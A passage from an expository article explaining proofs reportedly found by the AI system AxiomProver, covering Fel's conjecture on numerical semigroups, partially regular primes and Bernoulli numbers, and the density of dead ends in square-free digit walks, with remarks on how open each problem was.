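Fel's method was to differentiate an equation for Q repeatedly and then set z = 1. This method is awkward because differentiation does not produce powers. Differentiating z⁷ twice and setting z = 1 gives 7 × 6 = 42, but the corresponding term in G₂ is 7² = 49. For ⟨3, 5⟩, the second derivative of z + z² + z⁴ + z⁷ at z = 1 is 56, which is G₂ − G₁. Higher derivatives mix more of the gap power sums, and the derivatives of Q mix the sums Cₙ in the same way.

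Fel separated them with Stirling numbers, which convert between powers such as s³ and products such as s(s − 1)(s − 2). This leads to a system of equations in which each Kₚ depends on all the earlier ones. Fel found K₀ to K₃ by substituting one result into the next, and K₄ to K₆ with the software Mathematica. For higher cases, the paper reports "enormous technical difficulties" even with the software.

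The coefficients in these seven formulas were the polynomials Tₙ multiplied by binomial coefficients, and Fel based his conjecture on this pattern. He had also calculated T₀ to T₇ one at a time, and thought it "unlikely" that looking at them would lead to a general formula for Tₙ. The proof avoids both calculations because it never needs an explicit expression for any particular Kₚ or Tₙ.

### The proof

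#### An equation between polynomials

Let P(z) be the product of the factors 1 − zᵈ, one for each generator d, and let Φ(z) be the sum of z^g over the gaps g. Every non-negative whole number is either in the semigroup or a gap, so the Hilbert series plus Φ(z) is 1 + z + z² + …, or 1/(1 − z). Multiplying by P(z) and rearranging gives

Q(z) = P(z)/(1 − z) − P(z)Φ(z).

For ⟨3, 5⟩, P(z)/(1 − z) is 1 + z + z² − z⁵ − z⁶ − z⁷, and P(z)Φ(z) is z + z² − z⁵ − z⁶ − z⁷ + z¹⁵. Their difference is 1 − z¹⁵, as expected.

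Both P(z)/(1 − z) and P(z)Φ(z) are polynomials because 1 − z divides P(z), so the next step can replace z by eᵗ. Replacing z directly in the Hilbert series would fail because at t = 0 the series would become an infinite sum of ones.

#### Replacing z by eᵗ

The exponential function has the expansion

eᵏᵗ = 1 + kt + k²t²/2! + k³t³/3! + …

so replacing z by eᵗ turns zᵏ into a series that contains every power of k. Adding such series for several values of k gives power sums. A series in which the coefficient of tⁿ is aₙ/n! is the exponential generating function of the sequence a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.

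Φ(eᵗ) is the exponential generating function of the gap power sums Gₙ. For ⟨3, 5⟩, it is eᵗ + e²ᵗ + e⁴ᵗ + e⁷ᵗ, whose power series begins 4 + 14t + 35t², where the coefficient 35 is G₂/2!. Similarly, 1 − Q(eᵗ) is the exponential generating function of the syzygy sums Cₙ. For ⟨3, 5⟩, it is e¹⁵ᵗ.

#### A product for the polynomials Tₙ

Let A(t) be the exponential generating function of the polynomials Tₙ(σ). It is a product with one factor for each generator d:

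A(t) = the product of (eᵈᵗ − 1)/(dt) over all generators d.

This follows from multiplying out the factors eᵈᵗ − 1 on their own. Choosing either eᵈᵗ or −1 from each factor gives an alternating sum of exponentials, with one term for each selection of generators. When this sum is expanded in powers of t, its coefficients are the alternating sums of powers in Fel's definition of Tₙ, apart from an overall sign and the factorials. Dividing by all the factors dt makes the same adjustments as Fel's definition.

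P(eᵗ) is the product of the factors 1 − eᵈᵗ, so P(eᵗ) = (−1)ᵐDtᵐA(t).

The equation for Q also contains P(z)/(1 − z), which brings in the other substitution, δ. Taking the logarithm of A(t) turns the product into a sum:

log A(t) = σ₁t/2 + σ₂t²/24 − σ₄t⁴/2880 + …

Each term of log A(t) contains a single power sum σₖ, so replacing every σₖ with σₖ − 1 subtracts the logarithm of (eᵗ − 1)/t. This turns A(t) into B(t) = tA(t)/(eᵗ − 1). The same replacement gives the numbers 2ⁿTₙ(δ), so B(t) is their exponential generating function. It follows that P(eᵗ)/(1 − eᵗ) = −(−1)ᵐDtᵐ⁻¹B(t).

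#### Comparing coefficients

Putting these expressions into the equation for Q gives

1 − Q(eᵗ) = 1 + (−1)ᵐD · [tᵐ⁻¹B(t) + tᵐA(t)Φ(eᵗ)].

It remains to compare the coefficients of tᵐ⁺ᵖ. On the left, the coefficient is Cₘ₊ₚ/(m + p)!, which by the definition of Kₚ equals (−1)ᵐDKₚ/p!. On the right, the 1 at the start makes no contribution, and the bracket contributes two numbers:

- From B(t), the coefficient of tᵖ⁺¹, which is 2ᵖ⁺¹Tₚ₊₁(δ)/(p + 1)!.
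- From A(t)Φ(eᵗ), the coefficient of tᵖ, which is the sum of Tₚ₋ᵣ(σ)/(p − r)! × Gᵣ/r! for r from 0 to p.

Cancelling (−1)ᵐD and multiplying by p! gives Fel's formula. The left side becomes Kₚ. On the right, the first number becomes 2ᵖ⁺¹/(p + 1) · Tₚ₊₁(δ), and in the second, p!/((p − r)! r!) is the binomial coefficient (p choose r).

For ⟨3, 5⟩ and p = 0, we compare the coefficients of t². The coefficient is 15²/2 = 112.5 on the left and 15 × (3.5 + 4) = 112.5 on the right.

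The same equation gives the results Fel proved in 2017. The bracket has no power of t lower than tᵐ⁻¹, so C₁ to Cₘ₋₂ are zero, and the coefficient of tᵐ⁻¹ gives Cₘ₋₁.

It also confirms that every Kₚ is positive, which Fel had expected to follow from the conjecture. B(t) contains the factor (eᵈᵗ − 1)/(eᵗ − 1) for one generator d. This factor equals 1 + eᵗ + e²ᵗ + … + e⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ᵗ, so its coefficients are all positive, as are those of all the other series involved.

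### Why the proof is short

Fel's calculation and AxiomProver's proof both examine Q near z = 1, which corresponds to t = 0 when z = eᵗ. Using t instead of z simplifies the work. Differentiating eᵏᵗ with respect to t multiplies it by k each time, so its derivatives at t = 0 are the powers 1, k, k², k³ and so on. The proof therefore doesn't require Stirling numbers or solving equations one after another. The product for A(t) then handles all the polynomials Tₙ at once, and the rest of the proof is one equation and a comparison of coefficients.

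A short proof can still be hard to find, because someone has to choose the series first. Writing it in Lean also takes more work than you would expect from the summary, because it involves proving lemmas for steps a person would normally do in a line or two. Axiom describes these lemmas as results about series expansions, products and extracting coefficients.

The finished Lean proof uses little specialized mathematics. In the forum thread Nguyễn had started, Bryan Wang and Adam Topaz found that the proof needs to import only four Mathlib files and their dependencies. None of the four is about semigroups, syzygies or symmetric polynomials. One is about Bernoulli numbers, probably because dividing A(t) by (eᵗ − 1)/t means multiplying it by t/(eᵗ − 1), their exponential generating function.

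### The connection with Ramanujan

Axiom's announcement of the proof also mentioned Ramanujan, whose "lost notebook" dates from about 1920. The notebook contains a sequence of series in a variable q:

U₂ₙ(q) = (1²ⁿ⁺¹ − 3²ⁿ⁺¹q + 5²ⁿ⁺¹q³ − 7²ⁿ⁺¹q⁶ + …)/(1 − 3q + 5q³ − 7q⁶ + …)

The first, U₀, is 1. The next, U₂, begins 1 − 24q − 72q² and equals the Eisenstein series E₂. The coefficients of Eisenstein series come from sums of powers of divisors. Ramanujan also found that U₄ = (5E₂² − 2E₄)/3, and conjectured that every U₂ₙ is quasimodular, which here means that it is a polynomial in E₂, E₄ and E₆ of a particular weight. Bruce Berndt and colleagues confirmed the conjecture in the early 2000s.

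In July 2025, Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono (2025), in *Quasimodular forms arising from Jacobi's theta function and special symmetric polynomials*, showed that these series and Fel's polynomials have the same structure. If you replace each Eisenstein series E₂ₖ by the power sum X₂ₖ, then U₄ becomes (5X₂² − 2X₄)/3. Three times this expression appears at the end of the numerator of

T₄ = (15X₁⁴ + 30X₁²X₂ + 5X₂² − 2X₄)/240.

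The other terms come from U₀ and U₂ in the same way, multiplied by powers of X₁. This works for every Tₙ because the same exponential formula, with Bernoulli numbers as coefficients, generates both families, using the Eisenstein series in one case and the even power sums in the other.

The connection to Ramanujan is a reason to be interested in the polynomials Tₙ, but the proof of Fel's conjecture does not use it and needs no q-series or quasimodular forms.

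#### Fel's two other conjectures

The paper by Amdeberhan and colleagues settled two of Fel's conjectures about the polynomials themselves. One relates them to partitions, which are ways of writing a number as a sum. The number of ways to pay an amount s with coins worth 3 and 5 fluctuates irregularly around (s + 4)/15. In general, this trend is a polynomial in s whose coefficients involve another family of polynomials, fₙ. For example, f₂ = (3X₁² − X₂)/12 differs from T₂ in only one sign. Fel conjectured that changing the sign of X₂, X₄ and the other even power sums always turns Tₙ into fₙ.

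The signs come from the generating functions. The product for fₙ is the reciprocal of the product for Tₙ with t replaced by −t, so its logarithm has the same odd terms as the logarithm of the product for Tₙ, and its even terms have the opposite sign.

The other conjecture expresses each Tₙ with odd n in terms of those with smaller, even n and powers of T₁. The first case is

T₃/T₁³ = 3T₂/T₁² − 2.

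The constants at the end of the successive formulas are the tangent numbers 2, 16 and 272, with alternating signs. Tangent numbers appear in the power series for the tangent function. These identities also follow from the product, which is e to the power T₁t multiplied by a series with only even powers of t. The product's odd part divided by its even part is therefore the hyperbolic tangent of T₁t.

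The abstract presents the solutions of both conjectures as a benefit of the connection with Ramanujan, but the proofs use symbolic calculations with Bernoulli numbers and symmetric functions, and no q-series. One lemma gives a symbolic form of Tₙ that is equivalent to the product for A(t).

A 2025 paper already contained the product seven months before AxiomProver's proof, and it restated the semigroup formula as an open conjecture. Fel and Ken Ono both co-wrote that paper, and Ono also co-wrote the one presenting AxiomProver's proof. The 2025 paper did not take the remaining step, which was to replace z by eᵗ in the equation for the Hilbert numerator and compare coefficients. The new proof is therefore a fairly small advance on published work, although nobody had published it before.

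### What the input file contained

AxiomProver started with three files. One contained a single instruction, to state and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean, and another specified the version of Lean. According to Axiom, the third file, Fel_Conjecture.tex, had the conjecture and a self-contained list of definitions, covering numerical semigroups, the set of gaps, the Hilbert numerator, the numbers Kₚ and "the defining properties" of the polynomials Tₙ.

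AxiomProver therefore didn't have to guess the formula or search the literature for the meaning of its symbols. The repository that Chen and colleagues released includes a file for checking the paper's worked examples, but AxiomProver neither wrote nor used that file.

How much the definitions helped depends mainly on how the input file defined Tₙ. Fel originally defined these polynomials by alternating sums, but Axiom's post describes them as "defined by a generating function". That definition would have given the system the product for A(t), and its exponential series would have made eᵗ natural to try. With Fel's original definition, the system would have had to derive the product, which takes a few lines by hand.

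Axiom says that nobody gave the system hints after it started work, but this claim does not cover the choice of definitions in the file.

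## What was proved about regular primes and Bernoulli numbers?

The third result is about which primes divide the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers. In the 19th century, Ernst Kummer used this question to test whether his approach to Fermat's Last Theorem worked for a given prime p. The full test checks whether p divides the numerator of any even-numbered Bernoulli number up to Bₚ₋₃. AxiomProver proved that almost all primes pass the first part of the test, which covers Bernoulli numbers with an index up to roughly the square root of p. The proof multiplies these numerators together and limits how many different primes can divide the product.

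### Bernoulli numbers

Bernoulli numbers appear in the formulas for sums of powers, such as

1² + 2² + … + (N − 1)² = N³/3 − N²/2 + N/6

1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + (N − 1)⁴ = N⁵/5 − N⁴/2 + N³/3 − N/30.

The coefficient of N at the end of each formula is the Bernoulli number, so B₂ = 1/6 and B₄ = −1/30. The odd-numbered ones are all zero from B₃ onwards. The even-numbered ones start small but soon grow quickly:

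| B₆ | B₈ | B₁₀ | B₁₂ | B₁₄ | B₁₆ | B₁₈ | B₂₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/42 | −1/30 | 5/66 | −691/2730 | 7/6 | −3617/510 | 43867/798 | −174611/330 |

The sums can also be used to check whether a prime divides one of the numerators. Take a prime p of at least 5 and an even number 2k up to p − 3. The sum 1²ᵏ + 2²ᵏ + … + (p − 1)²ᵏ is always a multiple of p, and it is a multiple of p² exactly when p divides the numerator of B₂ₖ. For p = 7, the squares add up to 91 = 7 × 13 and the fourth powers to 2,275 = 7 × 325. Neither total is a multiple of 49, so 7 passes Kummer's test.

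### Kummer's regular primes

Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The hard cases are when n is an odd prime p. Kummer worked in a larger number system, called a cyclotomic field, which contains a complex number ζ ≠ 1 with ζᵖ = 1. There, xᵖ + yᵖ is the product of the p factors x + y, x + ζy, x + ζ²y and so on.

If Fermat's equation had a solution, these factors would multiply to zᵖ. When whole numbers with no common factor multiply to a p-th power, each is a p-th power, up to sign, because whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. Unique factorization can fail in cyclotomic fields, and p = 23 is the first prime for which it does.

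Kummer solved this by working with objects now called ideals, which do factor uniquely. Some ideals come from a single number and others don't. The elements of a finite group called the class group are classes of ideals, and its identity element is the class of ideals that come from a single number. When the factors have nothing in common, each one corresponds to the p-th power of some ideal I. Kummer needed I itself to come from a number. Since its p-th power does, the class of I has order 1 or p. If the size of the class group is not divisible by p, the group has no element of order p, so I must come from a number and the argument can continue.

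An odd prime p is regular if it does not divide the size of its class group, and irregular if it does. For p = 23 the class group has three elements, so 23 is regular even though unique factorization fails. For p = 37 the group has 37 elements, so 37 is irregular.

In 1850, Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for every regular prime exponent. He also showed that a prime p is regular exactly when it divides none of the numerators of B₂, B₄, …, Bₚ₋₃, so regularity can be checked by calculation. The only irregular primes below 100 are 37, 59 and 67.

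K. L. Jensen proved in 1915 that there are infinitely many irregular primes, as *Irregular primes with respect to Genocchi numbers and Artin's primitive root conjecture* (2018) recounts. Nobody has proved the same for regular primes, and *Borel's computation of the ranks of K-theory revisited* (October 2026) still lists the question as open. This is a little surprising, because regular primes seem to be the majority. MathWorld counts 171,548 regular primes among the 283,145 odd primes below four million, or 60.59 percent.

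Carl Ludwig Siegel conjectured in 1964 that the share tends to e^(−1/2), about 60.65 percent. *First-hit analysis of algorithms for computing quadratic irregularity* explains that Siegel assumed the numerators are spread evenly over the possible remainders on division by p, so each would have a 1 in p chance of being divisible by p. There are (p − 3)/2 numerators, so if the chances are independent, the probability that p divides none of them is (1 − 1/p)^((p − 3)/2), which approaches e^(−1/2) as p grows.

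### Partial regularity

Chen and colleagues shortened Kummer's test. They fixed a number α greater than 1/2 and kept only the Bernoulli numbers B₂ₖ with 2k no larger than

M(p) = √p/(ln p)ᵅ, rounded down.

A prime is partially regular if it divides none of these numerators. A larger α gives a shorter test.

The prime 691 is irregular because it divides the numerator of B₁₂. But √691/√(ln 691) is about 10.3, so the test stops at B₁₀ when α is just above 1/2, and no later for larger α. The prime 691 divides none of the numerators up to B₁₀, which are 1, −1, 1, −1 and 5, so it is partially regular for every permitted α.

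The table shows where the test stops for four irregular primes:

| Prime | First numerator it divides | M(p), α just above 1/2 | M(p), α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | B₃₂ | 3 | 1 |
| 691 | B₁₂ | 10 | 4 |
| 3,617 | B₁₆ | about 21 | 7 |
| 43,867 | B₁₈ | 64 | 19 |

The smallest prime that fails is 3,617 when α is just above 1/2 and 43,867 when α = 1.

The shortened test covers only a small part of Kummer's. For a prime near 10¹², it checks at most about 95,000 of the 500 billion numerators. Passing it is a much weaker condition than being regular, and would not have been enough for Kummer's proof.

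**Theorem 1.1.** For every α > 1/2 there is a constant C such that, for all large X, at most C · X/(ln X)²ᵅ primes up to X are not partially regular.

There are about X/ln X primes up to X, so the share that fails tends to zero.

### The proof

#### One product for all the primes

Fix a large X and let m = M(X). M(p) grows with p, except at some small primes, which the constant C can account for. Any other prime up to X that fails its own test must therefore divide one of the numerators up to Bₘ. Let P be the product of the absolute values of these numerators. Every such prime divides P, so it is enough to count the distinct prime factors of P.

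For m = 20, the product is

5 × 691 × 7 × 3617 × 43867 × 174611,

and 174611 = 283 × 617. Of all the infinitely many primes, only seven divide this product. Two of them, 5 and 7, are regular, because the numerators they divide come after the end of their own tests.

#### The size of the product

Euler's formula gives the size of a Bernoulli number. Apart from its sign, B₂ₖ is

2 · (2k)! · ζ(2k)/(2π)²ᵏ,

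where ζ(2k) = 1 + 1/2²ᵏ + 1/3²ᵏ + … is always less than 2. (This ζ is the Riemann zeta function, not Kummer's root of 1.) To get from the fraction to its numerator, we multiply by the denominator, so we also need to know how large that can be.

By the von Staudt–Clausen theorem of 1840, the denominator of B₂ₖ is the product of the primes q for which q − 1 divides 2k. For B₁₂, these primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13, so the denominator is 2,730. In general, the denominator is at most (2k + 1)!.

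The numerator is therefore smaller than 4 · (2k)! · (2k + 1)!, and its logarithm is at most a constant times k ln(2k). Adding these logarithms shows that ln P is at most a constant times m² ln m. Chen and colleagues multiply all the numerators up to B₂ₘ, which is more than they need but only changes the constant.

#### How many primes can divide it

A number with t distinct prime factors is at least the product of the first t primes. In the example with m = 20, P is about 6.7 × 10¹⁷. The product of the first 16 primes is about 3.3 × 10¹⁹, so P has at most 15 distinct prime factors.

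For large t, the logarithm of the product of the first t primes is about t ln t, so a large number n has at most a constant times ln n/ln ln n distinct prime factors. For P, ln P is at most a constant times m² ln m, and ln ln P is at least ln m. P therefore has at most a constant times m² distinct prime factors.

Since m is at most √X/(ln X)ᵅ, m² is at most X/(ln X)²ᵅ, which is the bound in the theorem.

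Chen and colleagues use the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how common primes are, to bound the number of prime factors. A more direct count also works. At most √X failing primes lie below √X, too few to matter. If t failing primes lie between √X and X, their product is larger than X^(t/2) and divides P, so t is at most 2 ln P/ln X. Because m is smaller than √X, ln m is less than half of ln X, and t is again at most a constant times m².

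### Why α must exceed 1/2

Dividing the bound by the number of primes up to X shows that the share of failures is at most about C/(ln X)²ᵅ⁻¹. This limit tends to zero only if α is greater than 1/2. At α = 1/2, the bound is a fixed share of the primes. For smaller α, the bound eventually exceeds the number of primes and gives no information.

This limit comes from the counting argument, and the true limit is probably much higher. Under Siegel's assumption, a prime p fails the shortened test with probability about M(p)/(2p), which tends to zero for any range that grows more slowly than p, such as p/ln p. If Siegel's conjecture is true, the result cannot extend to Kummer's full range, because about 39 percent of primes fail the full test.

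The gap in the number of exceptions is just as large. For α = 1, C = 10 and X = 10¹², the bound allows about 13 billion exceptions among the 37.6 billion primes up to X. Adding up the probabilities from Siegel's assumption gives roughly 1,500.

### The corollary on Vandiver's conjecture

Partial regularity also gives information about the class group. Let A be the set of elements of the class group whose order is a power of p. The cyclotomic field has p − 1 symmetries, each of which replaces Kummer's ζ by a power ζᵃ. These symmetries split A into p − 1 pieces, A(0) to A(p − 2). The symmetry that replaces ζ by ζᵃ acts on A(i) as multiplication by a number that leaves the same remainder as aⁱ when divided by p.

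Vandiver's conjecture, which Kummer had already stated in a letter of 1849, is that the pieces A(2), A(4), …, A(p − 3) are all trivial. The corollary is that for almost every prime, the even-numbered pieces up to A(M(p)) are trivial. It follows from Theorem 1.1 and two older theorems:

- Jacques Herbrand proved in 1932 that if p does not divide the numerator of B₂ₖ, then A(p − 2k) is trivial.
- Heinrich-Wolfgang Leopoldt proved in 1958 that if A(p − 2k) is trivial, then A(2k) is trivial too.

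Chen and colleagues cite the Herbrand–Ribet theorem, which includes both Herbrand's result and its much harder converse, which Ken Ribet proved in 1976. The corollary doesn't need the converse, but the converse shows, for example, that the piece A(679) is nontrivial for p = 691, because 691 divides the numerator of B₁₂. This doesn't imply that A(12) is nontrivial, since Leopoldt's theorem works in only one direction.

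Like the theorem, the corollary covers only a small part of the full range and doesn't identify the exceptions.

#### Other consequences

Ramanujan's tau function gives the coefficients of a modular form of weight 12, a function with a large group of symmetries. τ(n) always leaves the same remainder on division by 691 as the sum of the 11th powers of the divisors of n. For n = 2, τ(2) = −24 and the sum is 1 + 2¹¹ = 2,049. They differ by 2,073, which is 3 × 691. This congruence involves 691 because 691 divides the numerator of B₁₂. For almost every prime p, the new theorem rules out congruences of this type for all weights up to M(p).

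The paper also has a corollary about algebraic K-groups, which generalize the class group. For almost every p, the groups K₄ₖ₋₂ of the integers have no elements of order p when 2k is at most M(p).

Another corollary concerns p-adic L-functions, which are counterparts of the zeta function in a number system where divisibility by p determines size. For almost every p, the functions with even index 2k up to M(p) have no zeros on the p-adic integers. Chen and colleagues derive this from the main conjecture of Iwasawa theory, which Barry Mazur and Andrew Wiles proved in 1984, but it also follows from a classical congruence. All the values of such a function leave the same remainder on division by p, and one of the values is −(1 − p²ᵏ⁻¹)B₂ₖ/(2k). If p does not divide the numerator of B₂ₖ, that value is not divisible by p, so none of the values is zero.

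The paper's list of consequences includes a congruence that doesn't depend on the new theorem. For every prime p of at least 5, regular or not, and 2k at most p − 3, the sum of the 2k-th powers of 1 to p − 1 is congruent to B₂ₖ · p modulo p². The theorem adds that, for almost every p, p² does not divide these sums when 2k is at most M(p).

### The Lean proof and the extra run

AxiomProver proved Theorem 1.1 without hints, according to Chen and colleagues. They did not ask it to prove the theorems of Herbrand, Ribet or Leopoldt, so the computer check leaves out the corollaries about class groups. A separate project, *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean*, had already covered Kummer's theorem.

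More than 1,000 lines of the Lean proof are spent on the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, a classical result that is more precise than the counting argument needs. A classical formula writes Bₙ as a sum of fractions with denominators from 1 to n + 1, so the denominator of B₂ₖ is at most (2k + 1)!. The length of the file is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of the theorem it proves.

The human authors wrote the paper afterwards, without AI. They report that the Lean proof doesn't look much like theirs at first glance, because Lean requires every routine step to be written out and the system chose whatever route suited the library. They had to work out the ideas in the file before they could explain them.

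In further experiments, Chen and colleagues gave AxiomProver additional resources, including a formalization of the Prime Number Theorem that Alex Kontorovich maintains. In one of these runs, AxiomProver found that C = 10 works for every α above 1/2, and it avoided the von Staudt–Clausen theorem by directly proving a bound on the denominators. The system did not need Kontorovich's files. Axiom Math lists the Prime Number Theorem among the tools behind the main result. The proof in the paper uses the theorem, but some Lean versions may not.

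Chen and colleagues released the files for the extra run alongside the main proof, with commands for checking both against their formal statements.

The extra run improved the theorem by replacing an unspecified constant with 10, which is far from the best possible value. For large X, ln P is at most about (m² ln m)/4, which is less than (m² ln X)/8. Each failing prime close to X contributes about ln X to ln P, and there are too few much smaller primes to matter. Any constant above 1/8 therefore works once X is large enough. Even at α = 1/2, this shows that at least about seven in eight primes pass the test.

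### In what sense was this an open problem?

Axiom Math calls the task "an open problem" and, in the subtitle of its post, "a 350-year-old question". The 350-year-old question is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved in the 1990s by other methods. The new theorem doesn't contribute to that proof or show that there are infinitely many regular primes.

The question about partial regularity comes from the paper. Chen and colleagues cite Jensen's theorem and Siegel's conjecture as motivation, but they cite nobody who had asked the question before or tried to answer it. They thank three specialists, Ribet, Ashvin Swaminathan and Ila Varma, for comments on an earlier version. This makes it less likely that the authors overlooked a well-known result, though they could still have missed an obscure one.

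The theorem statement given to AxiomProver already contained the range √p/(ln p)ᵅ, the condition α > 1/2 and the bound X/(ln X)²ᵅ. The bound is the square of the range at X, which is what one gets by counting the prime factors of the product. Whoever wrote the statement had probably seen at least the outline of this argument, and a specialist could guess the method from it. AxiomProver still had to find a complete proof and write it in Lean, but there is no evidence that the problem had resisted earlier attempts.

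## How rare are dead ends among square-free numbers, and was the question open?

The fourth result is about dead ends, the square-free numbers that no added digit can extend to another square-free number. AxiomProver's formula gives their density in every number base. In base ten, the density is about 1.317 × 10⁻⁹, far below the prediction of a simple random model. The mathematician Leon Mirsky published the theorem behind the formula in 1947.

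### Walks along the square-free numbers

A digit walk starts with a whole number and adds one digit at a time on the right. The walk is square-free if every number in it is square-free. For example, the square-free walk 2, 21, 210, 2101, 21010 adds the smallest digit that works at each step. In *Walking to infinity along some number theory sequences*, Miller, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked whether a square-free walk can go on forever. They believe it can, and had already said so in an October 2020 preprint of the same title.

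They expect the opposite for primes. The share of primes among numbers with k digits shrinks as k grows, so a walk eventually has no prime to step to. The longest walk from a one-digit prime has eight numbers. The share of square-free numbers, by contrast, stays close to 6/π², or 60.79 percent, however long the numbers get, so a typical square-free number has several digits that extend it to another.

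A square-free walk can still get stuck. Miller and colleagues give the example 231546210170694222. It is square-free, and so is every number you get by removing digits from its right-hand end, so a walk that starts at 2 can reach it. No digit can follow it:

| Digit added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A square that divides the result | 4 | 121 | 361 | 49 | 4 | 25 | 9 | 169 | 4 | 289 |

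The squares in the table are those of the first eight primes, 2 to 19.

### The random model

Nobody knows how to prove that an infinite square-free walk exists, so Miller and colleagues studied a random version of the problem. In their model, every number is square-free with probability p = 6/π², independently of all the others. A given digit then fails with probability 1 − p, about 0.392, and all ten digits fail with probability

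(1 − p)¹⁰ ≈ 8.58 × 10⁻⁵.

That is the chance that a square-free number is a dead end. Multiplying it by p, the share of numbers that are square-free, gives a density of about 5.218 × 10⁻⁵, or one number in 19,000.

The model also gives the chance of an infinite walk. Let q be the probability that every walk from a given square-free number eventually stops. Each of the ten digits must either fail at once, with probability 1 − p, or lead to a square-free number from which every walk stops, with probability pq. So

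q = (1 − p + pq)¹⁰,

and the relevant solution is q ≈ 8.595 × 10⁻⁵. An infinite walk therefore exists from a given starting point with probability 0.99991. The value of q is only slightly larger than the chance of an immediate dead end, which means that in the model, a starting point that survives its first step is almost certain to have an infinite walk.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a simplification. On average, it does little harm. Among the square-free numbers up to a million, they found that appending a random digit gives another square-free number about 63.1 percent of the time, close to the model's 60.8 percent. The simplification becomes a problem when estimating how often all ten digits fail.

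### Why independence fails

The ten numbers you can reach from N, 10N through 10N + 9, are consecutive. Multiples of a square are evenly spaced, so one square can account for only a few of the ten failures. In the model, a quarter of all numbers are multiples of 4, but ten of them can occur in a row.

If a square-free number N is divisible by neither 2 nor 5, appending a 0 gives 10N, which is also square-free, so N is not a dead end. Miller and colleagues noticed this too, and used it to design a second model in which every other digit is 0.

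For the remaining square-free N, it helps to list the digits that each square can rule out:

- 4 rules out 0, 4 and 8 if N is even, and 2 and 6 if N is odd.
- 9 rules out exactly one digit, which lies between 1 and 8.
- 25 rules out 0 if N is divisible by 5, and 5 if N leaves remainder 2 on division by 5. Otherwise it rules out nothing.
- The square of a larger prime is at least 49, so it divides at most one of ten consecutive numbers. It never rules out 0, because it would then have to divide N.

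So 4, 9 and 25 together rule out at most five digits. Each of the other five is ruled out only if the square of a different prime, 7 or larger, divides the number formed with that digit. The smallest of these squares divide one number in 49, one in 121 and one in 169, so all five digits are very unlikely to be ruled out together.

Even the case with only five digits left is uncommon. It requires N to end in 02, 22, 42, 62 or 82, and 9 to rule out a digit that 4 and 25 do not. One whole number in 36 satisfies both conditions. Among those, the squares of larger primes rule out all five remaining digits about four times in 100 million. This case accounts for roughly 87 percent of all dead ends, including the 18-digit example above. In every other case, at least six digits are left.

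### The calculation in base 2

In base 2 the only digits are 0 and 1, so appending a digit to N gives 2N or 2N + 1. N is a dead end if it is square-free and neither 2N nor 2N + 1 is.

If N is odd and square-free, then 2N is square-free, so N is not a dead end. If N is even, then 4 divides 2N, so appending the digit 0 never gives a square-free number. The dead ends are therefore the even square-free numbers N for which 2N + 1 is not square-free.

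The first even square-free numbers are 2, 6, 10, 14 and 22. For the first four, 2N + 1 is 5, 13, 21 and 29, all square-free. For 22 it is 45, which is divisible by 9, so 22 is the smallest dead end. In binary, 22 is 10110, and its two extensions are 101100 (44, which is divisible by 4) and 101101 (45).

To find the density, start with the even square-free numbers. Such a number leaves remainder 2 on division by 4, which is true of a quarter of all numbers, and no odd prime square divides it. For each odd prime p, this second condition leaves a share 1 − 1/p² of the numbers. The density is

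¼ × (1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/25)(1 − 1/49)… = 2/π² ≈ 0.2026.

Now subtract the numbers in this set that are not dead ends, which are those for which 2N + 1 is also square-free. For each odd p, N now has to avoid two remainders on division by p², one that makes N divisible by p² and one that makes 2N + 1 divisible by p². These are never the same remainder, because N and 2N + 1 have no common factor. The density is

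¼ × (1 − 2/9)(1 − 2/25)(1 − 2/49)… ≈ 0.1613.

The density of dead ends in base 2 is 0.2026 − 0.1613 = 0.0413, which fits well with the four dead ends up to 100 (22, 58, 62 and 94). The random model predicts p(1 − p)², or about 0.093, more than twice the true value. In base ten the model is wrong by a factor of about 40,000, because many more digits have to fail together.

### The proof in base ten

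#### From failures to successes

It is hard to count numbers for which ten things go wrong, and much easier to count numbers for which several things go right. Inclusion–exclusion converts one into the other. Let s(n) be 1 if n is square-free and 0 if it isn't. Then the product

s(N) · (1 − s(10N)) · (1 − s(10N + 1)) · … · (1 − s(10N + 9))

is 1 if N is a dead end and 0 otherwise. Multiplying it out gives one term for each set S of digits. The term is s(N) times the factors s(10N + d) for the digits d in S, with a plus sign if S has an even number of digits and a minus sign if it has an odd number. Adding up over all N, the density of dead ends is an alternating sum of the densities C(S), where C(S) is the share of N for which N and all the numbers 10N + d with d in S are square-free.

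In base 2 there are four sets of digits:

| S | Numbers that must be square-free | C(S) | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | N | 0.60793 | + |
| 0 | N, 2N | 0.40528 | − |
| 1 | N, 2N + 1 | 0.48395 | − |
| 0 and 1 | N, 2N, 2N + 1 | 0.32263 | + |

The total is 0.04133, in agreement with the direct calculation. In base ten there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets.

#### Counting remainders

C(S) is calculated one prime p at a time. Let ν be the number of remainders on division by p² for which p² divides N or 10N + d for some d in S. The fraction of all numbers that avoid these remainders is 1 − ν/p².

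Suppose S contains only the digit 1. Then 10N + 1 is never divisible by 2 or 5, so for these two primes N only has to avoid being a multiple of 4 or 25, and ν = 1. For p = 3, N must avoid the remainders 0 and 8 on division by 9. For every larger prime there are again two remainders to avoid. So

C(S) = (1 − 1/4)(1 − 2/9)(1 − 1/25)(1 − 2/49)(1 − 2/121)… ≈ 0.505.

If being square-free were independent for N and 10N + 1, the answer would be p², where p is again 6/π², or about 0.370.

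A product like this, with one factor for each prime, is called an Euler product. Multiplying the factors is valid for any finite list of primes because, by the Chinese remainder theorem, every combination of remainders of N on division by 4, 9, 25 and so on occurs equally often.

For primes from 7 upwards, ν is one more than the number of nonzero digits in S, so the 1,024 sets involve only ten different infinite products. Only the factors for 2, 3 and 5 have to be calculated separately.

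#### The large primes

The remaining difficulty is that the Chinese remainder theorem handles only finitely many primes at once, and there are infinitely many. The proof uses a cutoff z and treats the primes above it separately.

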